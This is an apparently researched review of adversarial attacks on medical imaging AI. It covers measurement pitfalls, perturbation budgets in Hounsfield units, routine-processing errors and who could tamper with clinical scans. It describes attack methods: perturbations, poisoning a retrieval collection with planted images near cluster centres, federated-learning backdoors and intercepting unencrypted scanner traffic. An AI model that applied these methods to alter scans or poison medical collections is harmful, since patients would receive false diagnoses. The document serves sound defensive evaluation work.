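Suppose a model misdiagnoses 35 of 100 unaltered X-rays, and 61 of the same 100 after an attack. A paper might report this as a 61% success rate. But the model may have already been wrong on up to 35 of those 61, so the attack is only certain to have caused 26 errors. That is 40% of the 65 X-rays the model originally diagnosed correctly.

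The true share could be higher, because an attack can also correct a wrong answer by accident, and each correction offsets a newly wrong answer in the error total. If the attack had corrected all 35 original errors, all 61 wrong answers would be new, and it would have flipped 94% of the originally correct answers. This is very unlikely, since an untargeted attack pushes the model away from the correct answer. Calculating the exact share requires the model's answers for each image before and after the attack.

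Zhang and colleagues measured the 61% on GPT-4.1. The 35% is invented, because they gave no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, but high error rates on clean images are common. *HalluCXR* (2026) covers 15,408 outputs from six vision-language models, five of which fabricated findings on normal chest X-rays with almost complete confidence. Longer answers were more likely to contain fabrications, so an attack that only lengthened a model's answers would probably add false findings too.

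*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* counts only questions that the models answered correctly before the attack, so its success rate of more than 40% excludes errors they were already making. The rate may still include lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and almost any disturbance can change a guess. Researchers can measure this effect by adding random noise of the same size to the same images. If noise alone flips 10% of the correct answers, only the flips beyond that 10% are evidence that the calculated perturbation works.

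### Eighteen images

Shiroshima and Takemoto tested their transfer attack on GPT-5 with 18 images, and it succeeded 44% of the time. If that means 8 of the 18 images, the attack's true success rate on cancer images could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 66% (the 95% confidence interval).

If the rates combine one attempt per surrogate model, there were 54 attempts, which fits all four published transfer rates. If those attempts were independent, the interval for GPT-5 would narrow to between 32% and 58%. But three attempts on the same tumour are not independent, since an image that is easy to attack with one surrogate is probably easier with the others, so the uncertainty lies somewhere between this interval and the wider one. Either way, GPT-5's lead over MedGemma, 44% to 37%, could easily reverse with a new set of images. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, whose rate was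 6%, is too large to be chance.

Zhang and colleagues' 100 X-rays give an interval of about 51% to 70% for the success rate. That is narrow enough for most purposes, but the error rate on clean images is still missing.

### What counts as a success

An attack can easily make a model pick the wrong category out of four, as GPT-4.1 did, because random guessing is wrong 75% of the time. Irshad and colleagues set a harder test for their CT attack, which had to make the report omit or fabricate a high-risk finding such as a nodule. Scrambling the image might cause omissions but would rarely make the model report an 8 mm nodule. A 50% success rate at fabricating nodules would therefore be more alarming than a 75% success rate on the four-way choice.

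The reported success rate depends on how success is measured, even for the same attack on the same model. In *When Background Matters*, the MedFocusLeak attack scored 0.80 when a GPT-4 model rated BioMedLlama-Vision's descriptions of chest X-rays. When the researchers instead had BioMedLlama-Vision classify 100 chest X-rays by diagnosis and counted the errors, the rate was above 0.9. They did not report how often it misclassified the unaltered X-rays.

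Under the judge's instructions, a pair of reports with no meaningful difference in diagnosis scores 0.2 to 0.3. An attack that achieved nothing could therefore average 0.25, the score MedFocusLeak got on MedVLM-R1 at the smallest budget. But the instructions also call for a very low score for such pairs, so the judge may have used something nearer 0.

A judge model's ratings also need checking against another reader's, as *Medusa* did with DeepSeek's. *VSF-Med* shows how far wrong unchecked ratings can go. Its judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude, rate a medical model's answers from 0 (no impact) to 4 (critical impact) on eight scales, including misinformation, prompt injection and the effect on medical decisions. The total, out of 32, places the model in one of four risk tiers.

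The methods section gives a correlation between the two judges above 0.82 on every scale, but the results section gives correlations from 0.22 to 0.76. The lowest is for the persistence of attack effects, the scale with the largest reported effect. The reported average disagreement between the judges is 3.06 to 6.32 points, although ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 can differ by at most 4.

*VSF-Med* also reports its results in standard deviations of the ratings, so a hospital cannot work out from a rise of 0.90 in persistence how many reports contained a false finding. Most of the evidence concerns manipulated prompts, since the rise for image-based jailbreaks was only 0.06. The image changes include noise, checkerboards, arrows and hidden data, and none was computed from a model's gradients. In one example, the medical model LLaVA-Med gave the wrong location for a feeding tube on an X-ray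 with hidden data. The researchers attribute the error to the hidden data, but they compare the answer only with the reference answer, not with LLaVA-Med's answer for the unaltered X-ray.

### Grey steps and Hounsfield units

On a CT scan, the density change that a perturbation budget allows depends on the window, the range of densities that the software spreads across the available greys. A lung window is typically about 1,500 Hounsfield units wide. With 256 greys, each step covers about 6 units, so 2/255 allows a change of about 12 units and 16/255 about 94. Windows for soft tissue and brain are much narrower, so the same budgets allow smaller changes.

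| Budget | Lung window (1,500 units) | Soft-tissue window (400 units) | Brain window (80 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 8/255 | 47 | 13 | 2.5 |
| 16/255 | 94 | 25 | 5 |

In the lung, a change of 12 units would usually disappear in the scan's noise, which can vary by tens of units from pixel to pixel in thin slices. A change of 94 units is more likely to be visible. If neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, the lung looks grainier, as it would in a scan taken at a lower radiation dose. If a whole region moves up together, healthy lung at about −850 units rises to about −756, and a radiologist might read the result as a faint haze, in which case the change has arguably altered the scan's medical content.

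Radiologists also switch between windows. A change of 94 units is 16 grey steps in the lung window but 60 in the soft-tissue window, so a pattern that is hard to see in one could be obvious in the other.

The usual similarity measures do not establish whether people would notice the changes to an image. *When Background Matters* bases its claim of near-invisible changes partly on a similarity score of 0.85 from Med-CLIP, a medical image encoder. But adversarial perturbations exploit differences between what encoders detect and what people see, so an encoder's score is a poor guide to human perception. *VSF-Med* relies on SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity on which 1 means identical. It gives contradictory thresholds, requiring a score of at least 0.85 in one place and at most 0.85 in another. It also considered noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 grey levels, at which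 about a third of the pixels would change by more than 30 levels.

Many experiments also don't test whether the perturbation would reach the model. They start from an exported picture with 256 grey levels and feed the altered picture straight in. Hospital scanners usually store 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels, in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. To tamper with a stored scan, an attacker would have to convert the calculated change into Hounsfield units and add it to the original file. Copying the exported picture back would not work, because it has lost all the detail outside its display window.

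Storage itself is not much of an obstacle, since one grey step in the lung window covers about six stored levels. Windowing and resizing matter more:

- If the software uses a window 2,000 units wide instead of 1,500, the perturbation loses a quarter of its strength. Where a pixel lies well outside the window, the software turns it fully black or white and the change vanishes.
- If the software halves the width and height of the image, it averages every four pixels into one. Where the attacker moved those four up and down at random, only about half the strength typically remains.

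An attacker who knows the software can include both steps in the gradient calculation, so that pixels averaged together change in the same direction. *When Background Matters* assumes the attacker knows common resizing and windowing methods, but the altered image is already in the model's input format. The paper's scores therefore measure the perturbation's effect once it reaches the model. Researchers could test whether it would reach the model by saving the altered scan as a DICOM file and opening it through ordinary hospital software.

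### Models that hardly use the image

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* tests 17 models on a question about the spread of cancer to lymph nodes, using 129 slides from the public CAMELYON16 collection. The models answered when given a blank image, the whole slide and the lesion alone, and most gave the same answers in all three conditions.

A model that ignores the slide looks robust. Suppose 60% of the slides in a test are free of cancer and the model always answers "no metastasis". It scores 60% on both clean and perturbed slides, so the attack always fails, but the model misses every cancer in the test.

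The researchers then built a cleaner set of 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 slides, and measured the use of the image with a score they call evidence-weighted accuracy:

$$\text{EWA} = A_{\text{image}} \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{blind}}}{1 - A_{\text{blind}}}\right)$$

Here $A_{\text{image}}$ is the accuracy with the slide and $A_{\text{blind}}$ the accuracy with a blank image. The test used questions that general-purpose models could not answer from the text alone. SlideChat, the assistant for whole slides, was right 44.7% of the time with the slide and 41.0% without it. Adding the slide closed only 6% of the gap between 41.0% and a perfect score, and multiplying that by the 44.7% accuracy gives an EWA of 2.8%. No previously published model had an EWA above 4.3%.

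Wang and colleagues' attack through SlideChat's own encoder lowered the model's accuracy by only five points across all questions. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* found that seeing the slide raised SlideChat's accuracy by 3.7 to 6.2 points on three question sets. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the attack may have removed most of what SlideChat was getting from the tissue. If so, the small drop would reflect how little SlideChat used the slide more than its resistance to the attack.

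The same doubt applies to MedVLM-R1, which had the lowest score under MedFocusLeak, a result the researchers attributed to its reasoning. It answered 27.4% of the pathology questions correctly with the slide and 27.9% without. It may well read X-rays and MRI scans better than tissue, but crediting it with resistance on those would require comparing its answers with and without the scan. In *Lost in Volume*, Monon, Rahman and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether models that read whole CT volumes have learned the anatomy or mainly rely on expectation. On chest X-rays, the models in *HalluCXR* over-reported common findings and missed rare ones, as models relying on expectation would.

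### When the picture itself changes

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) tested an untargeted attack on seven image classifiers, which do not write text. The attack used a generator to create new X-rays instead of perturbing existing ones. *VSF-Med* wrongly credits the paper with a targeted attack that made a model overlook a pneumothorax.

The method notes which of 17 clinical signs a chest X-ray's written report mentions. It then changes the list of signs, edits the report's sentences to match, and gives the new report to a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted to chest X-rays. Some edits swap one sign of a disease for another sign of the same disease, and others add a second disease. The researchers made four new images for each of 3,590 X-rays, 14,360 in all.

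The attack succeeded on 88.2% of the images with an added disease and on 47.3% of the others. For the first group, a classifier passed only if its top two labels out of six were the original and the new one. There are 15 possible pairs, so a classifier that ranked the labels at random would fail 93% of the time. The classifiers therefore did little better than chance on these images, though the cause can't be determined from the failure rate alone.

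The correct answer is also unclear for many of these images. More than half of the images with an added disease began as healthy X-rays. If the generator drew pneumonia as instructed, the chest is no longer healthy, but the classifier still had to rank "healthy" in its top two to be counted as correct. A classifier that ranked pneumonia first and fluid around the lung second would count as fooled.

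Rafferty and colleagues did not include images generated from unedited reports, which would have shown how many failures came from the generator. The classifiers were also weak on real X-rays, with an average precision for cancer of at most 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment is a reasonable stress test on synthetic X-rays with two diseases, but its success rates provide almost no evidence about the effect of small perturbations to a real scan.

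### What a trustworthy experiment would report

A hypothetical experiment on fabricated lung nodules uses 200 CT scans that radiologists agree show no nodule. The counts below are invented.

| Version of the scan | Nodule reported, all 200 scans | Nodule reported, the 180 scans the model first read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20 | 0 |
| Random noise, same budget | 26 | 6 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 106 | 90 |

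The raw success rate is 53%. The attack flipped 90 of the 180 correct readings, or 50% (95% interval about 43% to 57%), while noise flipped 3%. A second group of 200 scans with real nodules would measure the rate of missed findings. Running the model on blank images would show how many of its correct readings depended on the scan.

The researchers would report the perturbation budget in Hounsfield units along with the window, and would save each altered scan in the hospital format before the model read it. If a judge model decided whether a report described a nodule, they would publish how often it agreed with radiologists. A radiologist who did not know which scans had been altered would then read all of them again. If that radiologist saw a nodule on 10 of the 90 flipped scans, the researchers would subtract those 10, leaving 80 successes out of 180, or 44%.

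## Can ordinary image processing cause the same errors without an attacker?

Ordinary image processing can make a model miss disease or report disease that is absent, though much less often than deliberately searching for harmful settings does. Every scan changes before it reaches the model. An uneven magnetic field can make one side of an MRI scan brighter, patient movement can blur it, and a metal hip implant can cause streaks across a CT slice. Software then applies a window, resizes the image and often compresses it.

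Ordinary image processing can change pixel values more than an attacker does. If a hospital widens its lung window from 1,500 to 2,000 Hounsfield units and keeps the centre at −600, tissue with the density of water becomes about 25 grey steps darker. That is three times the change allowed by an attack budget of 8/255, yet no radiologist would think the patient had changed.

An attack differs in how the change comes about. Suppose 200 combinations of settings are plausible for a scan, and the model misreads the scan under four of them. If the hospital's settings vary at random, the model misreads the scan 2% of the time. An attacker who can choose the settings needs only one of the four and succeeds every time. With $S$ for the set of plausible settings, $c(I)$ for the image after processing with settings $c$, and $e$ equal to 1 for a misreading and 0 otherwise:

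$$R_{\text{routine}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} e(c(I)), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{c \in S}\, e(c(I))$$

Validation needs to measure both the error rate under routine image processing and the worst case. The routine rate predicts how many patients will be affected in ordinary use. The worst case shows what someone could cause deliberately, and searching for it can also reveal a rare combination of processing steps that a sample of ordinary scans would miss.

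### A search for harmful settings

In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an attack entirely from changes that resemble routine processing. The acquisition step adds smooth shading across the image. The display step changes the window, the tone curve and the number of grey levels. The export step shrinks, re-enlarges and compresses the image. The attack tries each step alone, each pair, and all three in order.

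A limit per pixel would rule out most of these changes, so the researchers limited them with SSIM, the structural similarity measure. It compares small patches $u$ and $v$ at the same position in two images:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_u\mu_v + C_1}{\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{uv} + C_2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance (a measure of contrast) and $\sigma_{uv}$ the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep both fractions stable in flat, dark areas. The score for an image is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

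CoDA requires a score of at least 0.90, or 0.80 in a looser version, for both the whole image and the part that shows the body. If a candidate image scores lower, the method blends it with the original until it passes.

SSIM is not very sensitive to smooth changes. Brightening a mid-grey patch by 25 grey steps lowers the score by less than 0.02. Halving a patch's contrast without changing its average brightness lowers the score only to about 0.80, so an entire scan altered this way would still pass the looser threshold. A faint haze in the lung might no longer be visible, and a radiologist might then make the same mistake as the model.

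For each image, the search tries many settings and keeps those that most favour the wrong answer. It needs the model's similarity scores but not its weights. The targets were four CLIP-style models used to detect whether disease was present in 100 diseased and 100 healthy images of each type. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack at the 0.80 threshold.

| Model | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Abdominal CT |
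|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 81.5% → 44.0% | 64.0% → 24.5% | 57.5% → 22.0% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 65.0% → 44.0% | 58.5% → 42.5% | 54.0% → 8.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 78.5% → 57.0% | 50.5% → 32.5% | 54.0% → 40.0% |
| Rad-CLIP | 93.0% → 50.5% | 85.5% → 28.0% | 50.0% → 30.0% |

Rad-CLIP's result on chest X-rays is the most striking. It classified 171 of the 200 correctly before the attack and 56 after, so the attack flipped at least 115 of those 171 correct answers, or 67%. At the stricter threshold of 0.90, its accuracy still fell to 33.5%. The CT results show little, because no model did much better on the unaltered scans than the 50% expected from guessing. The same is true of BMC-CLIP on X-rays. Accuracy also does not distinguish healthy patients labeled ill from ill patients labeled healthy.

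Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of changes do more damage than any single step. Their method partly guarantees this, because the final attack uses the most harmful of the seven combinations, including single steps, for each image. The results for single steps are more informative. On Rad-CLIP's X-rays, shading alone reduced accuracy to 68%, export to 52% and display to 40%. Display changes were also the most harmful single step in nearly every other test, so a hospital with limited time should test window and tone settings first.

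The paper's attack success rates for each combination are harder to use. For BiomedCLIP on brain MRI, the reported success rate for export changes alone is 100%, yet those changes lowered accuracy only from 81.5% to 76.5%. The rate probably covers only the few images for which export was the most harmful choice.

None of these figures estimates how often routine processing causes an error. That includes the paper's results for "random" search, which keeps the worst of many random settings. If one random setting had a 2% chance of flipping an answer, 100 independent tries would have an 87% chance of flipping it at least once. In the experiments, more tries produced more errors, up to a point.

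### Could another AI model recognise the altered images?

Chen and colleagues also asked general-purpose models from the GPT and Gemini families, and the medical models MedGemma and Lingshu, to act as auditors, judging whether an image was a plausible product of clinical scanning and delivery rather than looking for disease. In a single reply, each model gave a verdict, its confidence and a sentence of technical evidence, then a final verdict after a challenge from an imagined colleague.

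The general-purpose models were fairly reliable on unaltered images but much less reliable on altered ones, where they made errors with high confidence. The medical models scored 0% on all three types of altered image. A model that calls every image genuine would also score 0%, so the result may reflect the models giving the same answer every time more than any effect of the attack.

The auditing task is also questionable, because CoDA imitates routine processing and an auditor that accepts its images as plausible is not clearly wrong. An auditor strict enough to reject them would probably also reject many genuine scans with an unusual window.

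### Corruptions that nobody searched for

CoDA took its brain MRI and chest X-ray protocol from *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025). That study added noise, motion, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping at preset strengths that left the images readable, without searching for harmful settings. Average accuracy fell by about 3% of its original value on brain MRI, 9% on retinal scans and 10% on chest X-rays.

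BiomedCLIP was right on 77% of the unaltered brain scans and 80% of those with weak noise, whereas CoDA nearly halved its accuracy. The alterations differed, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much CoDA's search adds to the harm. On chest X-rays, however, weak noise cut BiomedCLIP's accuracy from 76% to 47%. Cropping the brain scans raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13%, probably by removing blank background.

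The clearest case of fabricated findings came from real photographs of the retina, where MedGemma reported diabetic eye disease in eyes without it. Its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it called healthy, was 77.5% lower in relative terms on poor but readable photographs than on good ones. The good and poor photographs showed different eyes, so differences between patients may explain some of the gap.

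*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 40 image corruptions without any adversarial search. Twelve were general, such as blur and compression, and 28 imitated faults of particular equipment, such as metal streaks on CT, ghost images on MRI and uneven staining on tissue slides. The five severity levels were defined by SSIM, ranging from 0.90–0.98 down to 0.50–0.59.

- **Answering questions:** Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67% by 36 points. GPT-4o-mini fell from 50% by about 6 points, and MedGemma lost only 3.
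- **Locating a finding with a box:** MedGemma fell from 65% to 22% and MedGemma 1.5 from 69% to 29%, after extra training for this task that adjusted only a small set of weights. Compression and noise did the most damage.
- **Writing captions:** All models were stable, losing less than 0.02 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with a reference.

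The stable captions are weak evidence of safety, because changing "no effusion" to "effusion" removes only one word and would hardly change a caption's score, yet it adds a fabricated finding. SSIM is also a flawed measure of severity because it compares patches at the same position. Rotating a scan slightly lowers SSIM a lot without hiding anything, while a blur with a higher SSIM might erase a small nodule.

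In *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists set the severity of the image degradation instead. The lower level left the diagnostic features intact, and the higher level made diagnosis difficult but still possible. Average accuracy across 40 models and 18 kinds of degradation fell by only 3 points, mostly at the higher level.

The models' confidence did not fall when their accuracy did. Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking the same question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were. In one example, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT scan but missed it on a degraded copy where it was still visible, with similar confidence both times. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* reports confident wrong answers from four medical models under similar conditions. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a model's consistency to flag a degraded scan.

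### Unusual anatomy

Models get some genuine, unaltered images wrong even though people find them easy. Computer scientists call these images natural adversarial examples. They are not adversarial perturbations, because nobody computed a change to cause the error.

In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 medical images of rare anatomy, such as extra fingers, fused kidneys or a heart on the right side, with 100 images of typical anatomy. They asked 25 models simple questions, such as how many kidneys an image shows. The models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5 scored 80% and 44%. Three medical students averaged 91% and 83%, so the images were readable.

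The models' errors were mostly reports of typical anatomy when the image showed something unusual. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models reported two kidneys 96% of the time. A prompt that mentioned possible rare anatomy improved most models' scores by 4 to 14 points, while larger models and longer reasoning made little difference. When Mayer and colleagues falsely hinted that the anatomy was unusual, the models failed on typical images instead.

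An attacker should therefore be able to induce an answer such as "two normal kidneys" easily, as with the stock phrases in CT reports. When asked whether anything in the image was atypical, however, the models answered yes for most images of both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the real anomaly in only 34% of the rare cases it flagged.

### When the evidence is missing or the question is wrong

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models say so when they cannot see the relevant part of a scan, as a careful reader would. It used 300 radiology cases that four radiologists prepared or checked. Some questions had a false premise, such as asking about the size of a collapsed lung on an X-ray that shows none. One of the five answer options rejected the premise, and any other choice counted as a silent failure.

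| Reader | Correct on the original question | Silent failures on false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% |

The only radiologist tested had not helped write the questions. All the models failed several times as often as the radiologist, and GPT-4o did even worse on the most dangerous conditions, failing on 69%. The companies have since replaced the newest models in the table.

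In these questions the image was intact and only the wording was false. In another test, Jiang and colleagues covered the relevant region with grey, so the correct answer was that the image was insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 49.5 points less accurate on these images than on images showing only that region, so it gave the correct answer at most about half the time. The radiologist's accuracy differed by 4.5 points between the two sets. An adversarial perturbation leaves no grey box, so the image contains even less to indicate that a model should decline to answer.

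Models also struggle with simpler checks. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether an image was fit to read, for example whether it showed the right body part in a plausible orientation. The models were unreliable, and several reported anomalies on normal images.

### Does a model that withstands routine changes withstand attacks?

MedGemma lost only 3 points on questions about corrupted images, the smallest loss in Cui and colleagues' comparison. But Shiroshima and Takemoto's attacks, which used its weights, succeeded more than 80% of the time. Although the two studies used different images and questions, the gap is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on random noise gives almost no protection against adversarial perturbations.

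A model's answers can also be stable because it barely uses the image, as with the pathology models that gave the same answers for a blank slide. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tests for this with a blank image, a scrambled copy of the scan, and a similar image from another case.

A model's failures on routine image changes are more informative about attacks than its successes. Anyone who can choose a scan's window or compression can pick the settings that cause errors, so the error rate under routine changes is a minimum for the error rate that person could cause. It doesn't show how small a pixel-level perturbation would need to be, because a model can depend heavily on the window and still be hard to fool within 2/255. Likewise, resistance to perturbations within 8/255 doesn't guarantee resistance to a window change that moves pixels by 25/255.

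Routine errors also make an attack harder to recognise. According to *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, adversarial perturbations can look like harmless artefacts of preprocessing or image encoding. If ordinary processing changes 2% of a model's reports, then 20 changed reports in 1,000 are not a sign of tampering. A hospital that has never measured its own rate cannot tell whether 40 changed reports would be a sign of tampering.

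## Who could tamper with a clinical image, and would this be their easiest route?

Many people could tamper with a clinical image, because it passes through several computers, and often several organisations, before a model reads it. Legitimate handlers, such as a clinic that bills for a procedure, have the clearest motive. A computed perturbation is rarely the easiest route for them. Writing text into the image takes less skill, and a forged scan misleads the doctor as well as the model. A perturbation is mainly useful when the model's answer determines an outcome and people who look at the image must not notice the tampering.

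### From scanner to report

The computer that controls the scanner sends each scan in DICOM format over the hospital network to the PACS, the system that stores images and passes them to radiologists and other departments. Software may then send a copy to a model, which can run in the hospital or on an outside company's servers. Some images skip the first steps because an outside clinic made them or the patient took them with a phone.

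| Where the image is | Who can normally reach it | What they would still need for a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's control computer | Technicians, the manufacturer's engineers | Which model will read the scan, and how software prepares the image for it |
| Hospital network | IT staff, anyone who connects a device unnoticed | The same facts, and a method fast enough to finish before anyone reads the scan |
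| PACS | Radiology and IT staff, other departments, the software supplier | Details of the model, and which patient's scan to change |
| Upload to a cloud model | The person uploading, makers of browser add-ons, the model's provider | A similar open model, except for the provider, who has the weights |
| Outside clinic or disc | The clinic, the patient | Which model the hospital uses |
| Patient's own photograph | The patient | An open model similar to the one behind the service |
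| Reference collection | Its editors and contributors | Roughly what images and reports it holds |

Getting access to the image file can be the easy part of an attack. With a hospital's permission, the *CT-GAN* researchers took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. The hospital's PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

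That test is several years old, but similar weaknesses persist. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) describes a security tester who found a hospital's MRI machines on the same network as its guest Wi-Fi, with patient data travelling unencrypted. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, November 2026) reports the recall of a widely used PACS over a security flaw.

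A radiologist may read a scan minutes after it is taken, so an attacker on the network would have to alter it automatically. PGD can require hundreds of gradient calculations for each image. A pattern computed in advance, like the one Wang and colleagues made for tissue tiles, would avoid these calculations during the attack.

Other attackers would not need to enter the hospital's network. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals routinely receive images from outside providers, on discs or through servers that are not all equally well protected. They also note that a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor sends to a model over the web.

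A patient who photographs a rash controls every pixel before anyone else sees the file, and could even alter the image as the camera captures it. Finlayson and colleagues tested a visible patterned patch that works on any image, and suggested that someone could fix one to a camera's lens. Patches computed with the classifier's weights cut its accuracy to below 1%, and patches computed on a separately trained copy cut it to below 10%. Anyone who looked at the picture would see the patch, so this route suits a system whose images no person checks.

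### Reference collections

If a system looks up similar cases before it writes a report, an attacker can also target the model that finds them or the collection it searches.

*Medusa*, the attack that made normal X-rays yield pneumonia reports, exploits the first. The attacker knows that the system uses a medical CLIP-style retriever but not which one, and has no access to the weights. The researchers computed the perturbations on several open medical models and one general-purpose CLIP model. The attack's success depended mostly on the retriever, so an attacker does not need to fool the language model if the retriever is weak.

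Attacking the second target requires no access to the patient's image. The collection in the *Medusa* experiments drew partly on Wikipedia and MDWiki, a medical wiki, so a contributor to such a source could influence reports at hospitals they have never visited.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes how a few planted entries can affect many patients. The target system compares the patient's image with stored images and retrieves the closest one with its report. Chest X-rays resemble one another closely, so their features form clusters. The researchers grouped a sample of the collection into 40 clusters and perturbed one planted image for each, to move its features towards the cluster's centre. This put the planted images' features close to those of many future patients' scans. A language model rewrote the attached reports by changing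 the severity of a finding, substituting a similar-looking disease or altering the advice on follow-up.

The 40 planted entries made up less than 1% of the collection. They lowered performance by an average of 8.78% across five models and several tasks, but the effect varied widely. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, GPT-5's score for classifying bowel tissue fell from 92 to about 73, averaged over two retrievers. On the tissue images that retrieved a planted entry, it did no better than guessing. Its score on true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays fell only from 94 to 93. The patient's own scan is never altered, so checking it for tampering would find nothing.

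The attack requires a sample of the collection, which the researchers expect an attacker could get by querying the system. Someone who can edit the collection would already have one and could write a false report without computing anything, though the system would retrieve that entry less often.

### Training shared between hospitals

Hospitals can use federated learning to train a model together without exchanging patients' scans. Each hospital trains a copy on its own images and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server, which combines them. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Secure yet fragile*, using five simulated hospitals, a CLIP model and three collections of small medical images.

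Every hospital that shares the model holds a full copy, so someone inside any one of them can mount a white-box attack. At the smallest perturbation budget, PGD cut accuracy on tissue images from 85% to 38% for a model trained with the standard method of averaging all the hospitals' updates. The encoder was a public CLIP model that the hospitals did not retrain, so an outsider could also have attacked it.

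A participant can also corrupt the training. In a backdoor attack, a hospital's training images cause the model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger pattern appears. On tissue images, the standard method had a 99.93% success rate, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85% to 19%. The model was probably giving the same answer to nearly everything, which any routine test would have exposed.

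The results for another method, FedProx, are more worrying despite a lower success rate, because hospitals checking only accuracy on ordinary images would not have noticed the attack. FedProx limits how far each hospital's copy of the model can drift from the shared one. On tissue images, the backdoor worked 51% to 56% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 76%, about the same as without the attack. With a third method, FedPer, the backdoor worked about 10% of the time, no better than chance with nine tissue types. But each hospital kept its own final layer and the encoder never changed, so the hospitals seem to have shared nothing they had learned.

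### Who would gain

The best-known argument about motives comes from Finlayson and colleagues, who attacked three image classifiers in 2018. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax on chest X-rays and melanoma in close-ups of the skin, with accuracies of 91%, 95% and 88% on unaltered images. PGD with access to the weights reduced all three accuracies to zero. Perturbations computed on separately trained copies reduced them to 0.01%, 15% and 38%. These copies had the same design as the targets, which makes transfer easier than it would be against an unknown product.

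They argue that the way American health care pays for treatment creates a motive to do this. Many dermatologists earn a fee for each procedure, and one in Florida was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary ones. An insurer might respond by requiring an algorithm to confirm from the image that surgery is needed. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb the images of borderline moles, on which experts already disagree.

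An insurer could do the reverse. If official rules required it to pay for eye surgery whenever an algorithm confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could save money by perturbing mildly positive photographs so that the algorithm classified them as healthy. More money is at stake in drug trials. Finlayson and colleagues cite median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. If regulators let an algorithm measure tumours on the trial's scans, the company running the trial could alter the scans to make its drug look effective, and could even publish the altered scans afterwards.

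Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, including co-authors from Harvard Law School, made the argument in the *Science* article *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). Finlayson played down the idea that such attacks would be used for murder. Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) quotes him as saying, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person." He saw the attacks as an extension of existing billing practices, in which some doctors and hospitals charge for more expensive procedures than they performed.

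The argument that someone would tamper with a clinical image depends on two conditions: the model's answer affects payment, and the person supplying the image wants a different answer than the model's owner does. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson proposes checking for this mismatch and accepts that many uses of machine learning in medicine may not have it. There is little mismatch when a hospital runs a report generator for its own radiologists, since the hospital supplies the scans and wants correct reports. The mismatch is much larger when an insurer automatically checks a clinic's images.

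Even in insurance fraud, the image may not be the easiest thing to falsify. Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, attacked fraud-detection software by slightly altering claims records. A fraudster who controls the paperwork would need to alter the image only if the insurer checked it.

Patients and outsiders have motives too. *Medusa* describes someone who makes a system produce a wrong diagnosis to support a fraudulent claim against the hospital. *CT-GAN* suggests that someone might add cancer to a politician's scan, spoil a competitor's research or add a fracture to their own scan for an insurance payout. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones.

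A perturbation would be a poor choice for that extortionist, because the hospital could turn the model off and have radiologists read the scans, which would still show the patient's true condition. Forged scans would leave the hospital with no reliable images. Extortion also works without altering any image, since blocking access to scans causes immediate harm and requires no knowledge of the hospital's models. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) bases its count on news stories and public announcements.

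### Has it ever happened?

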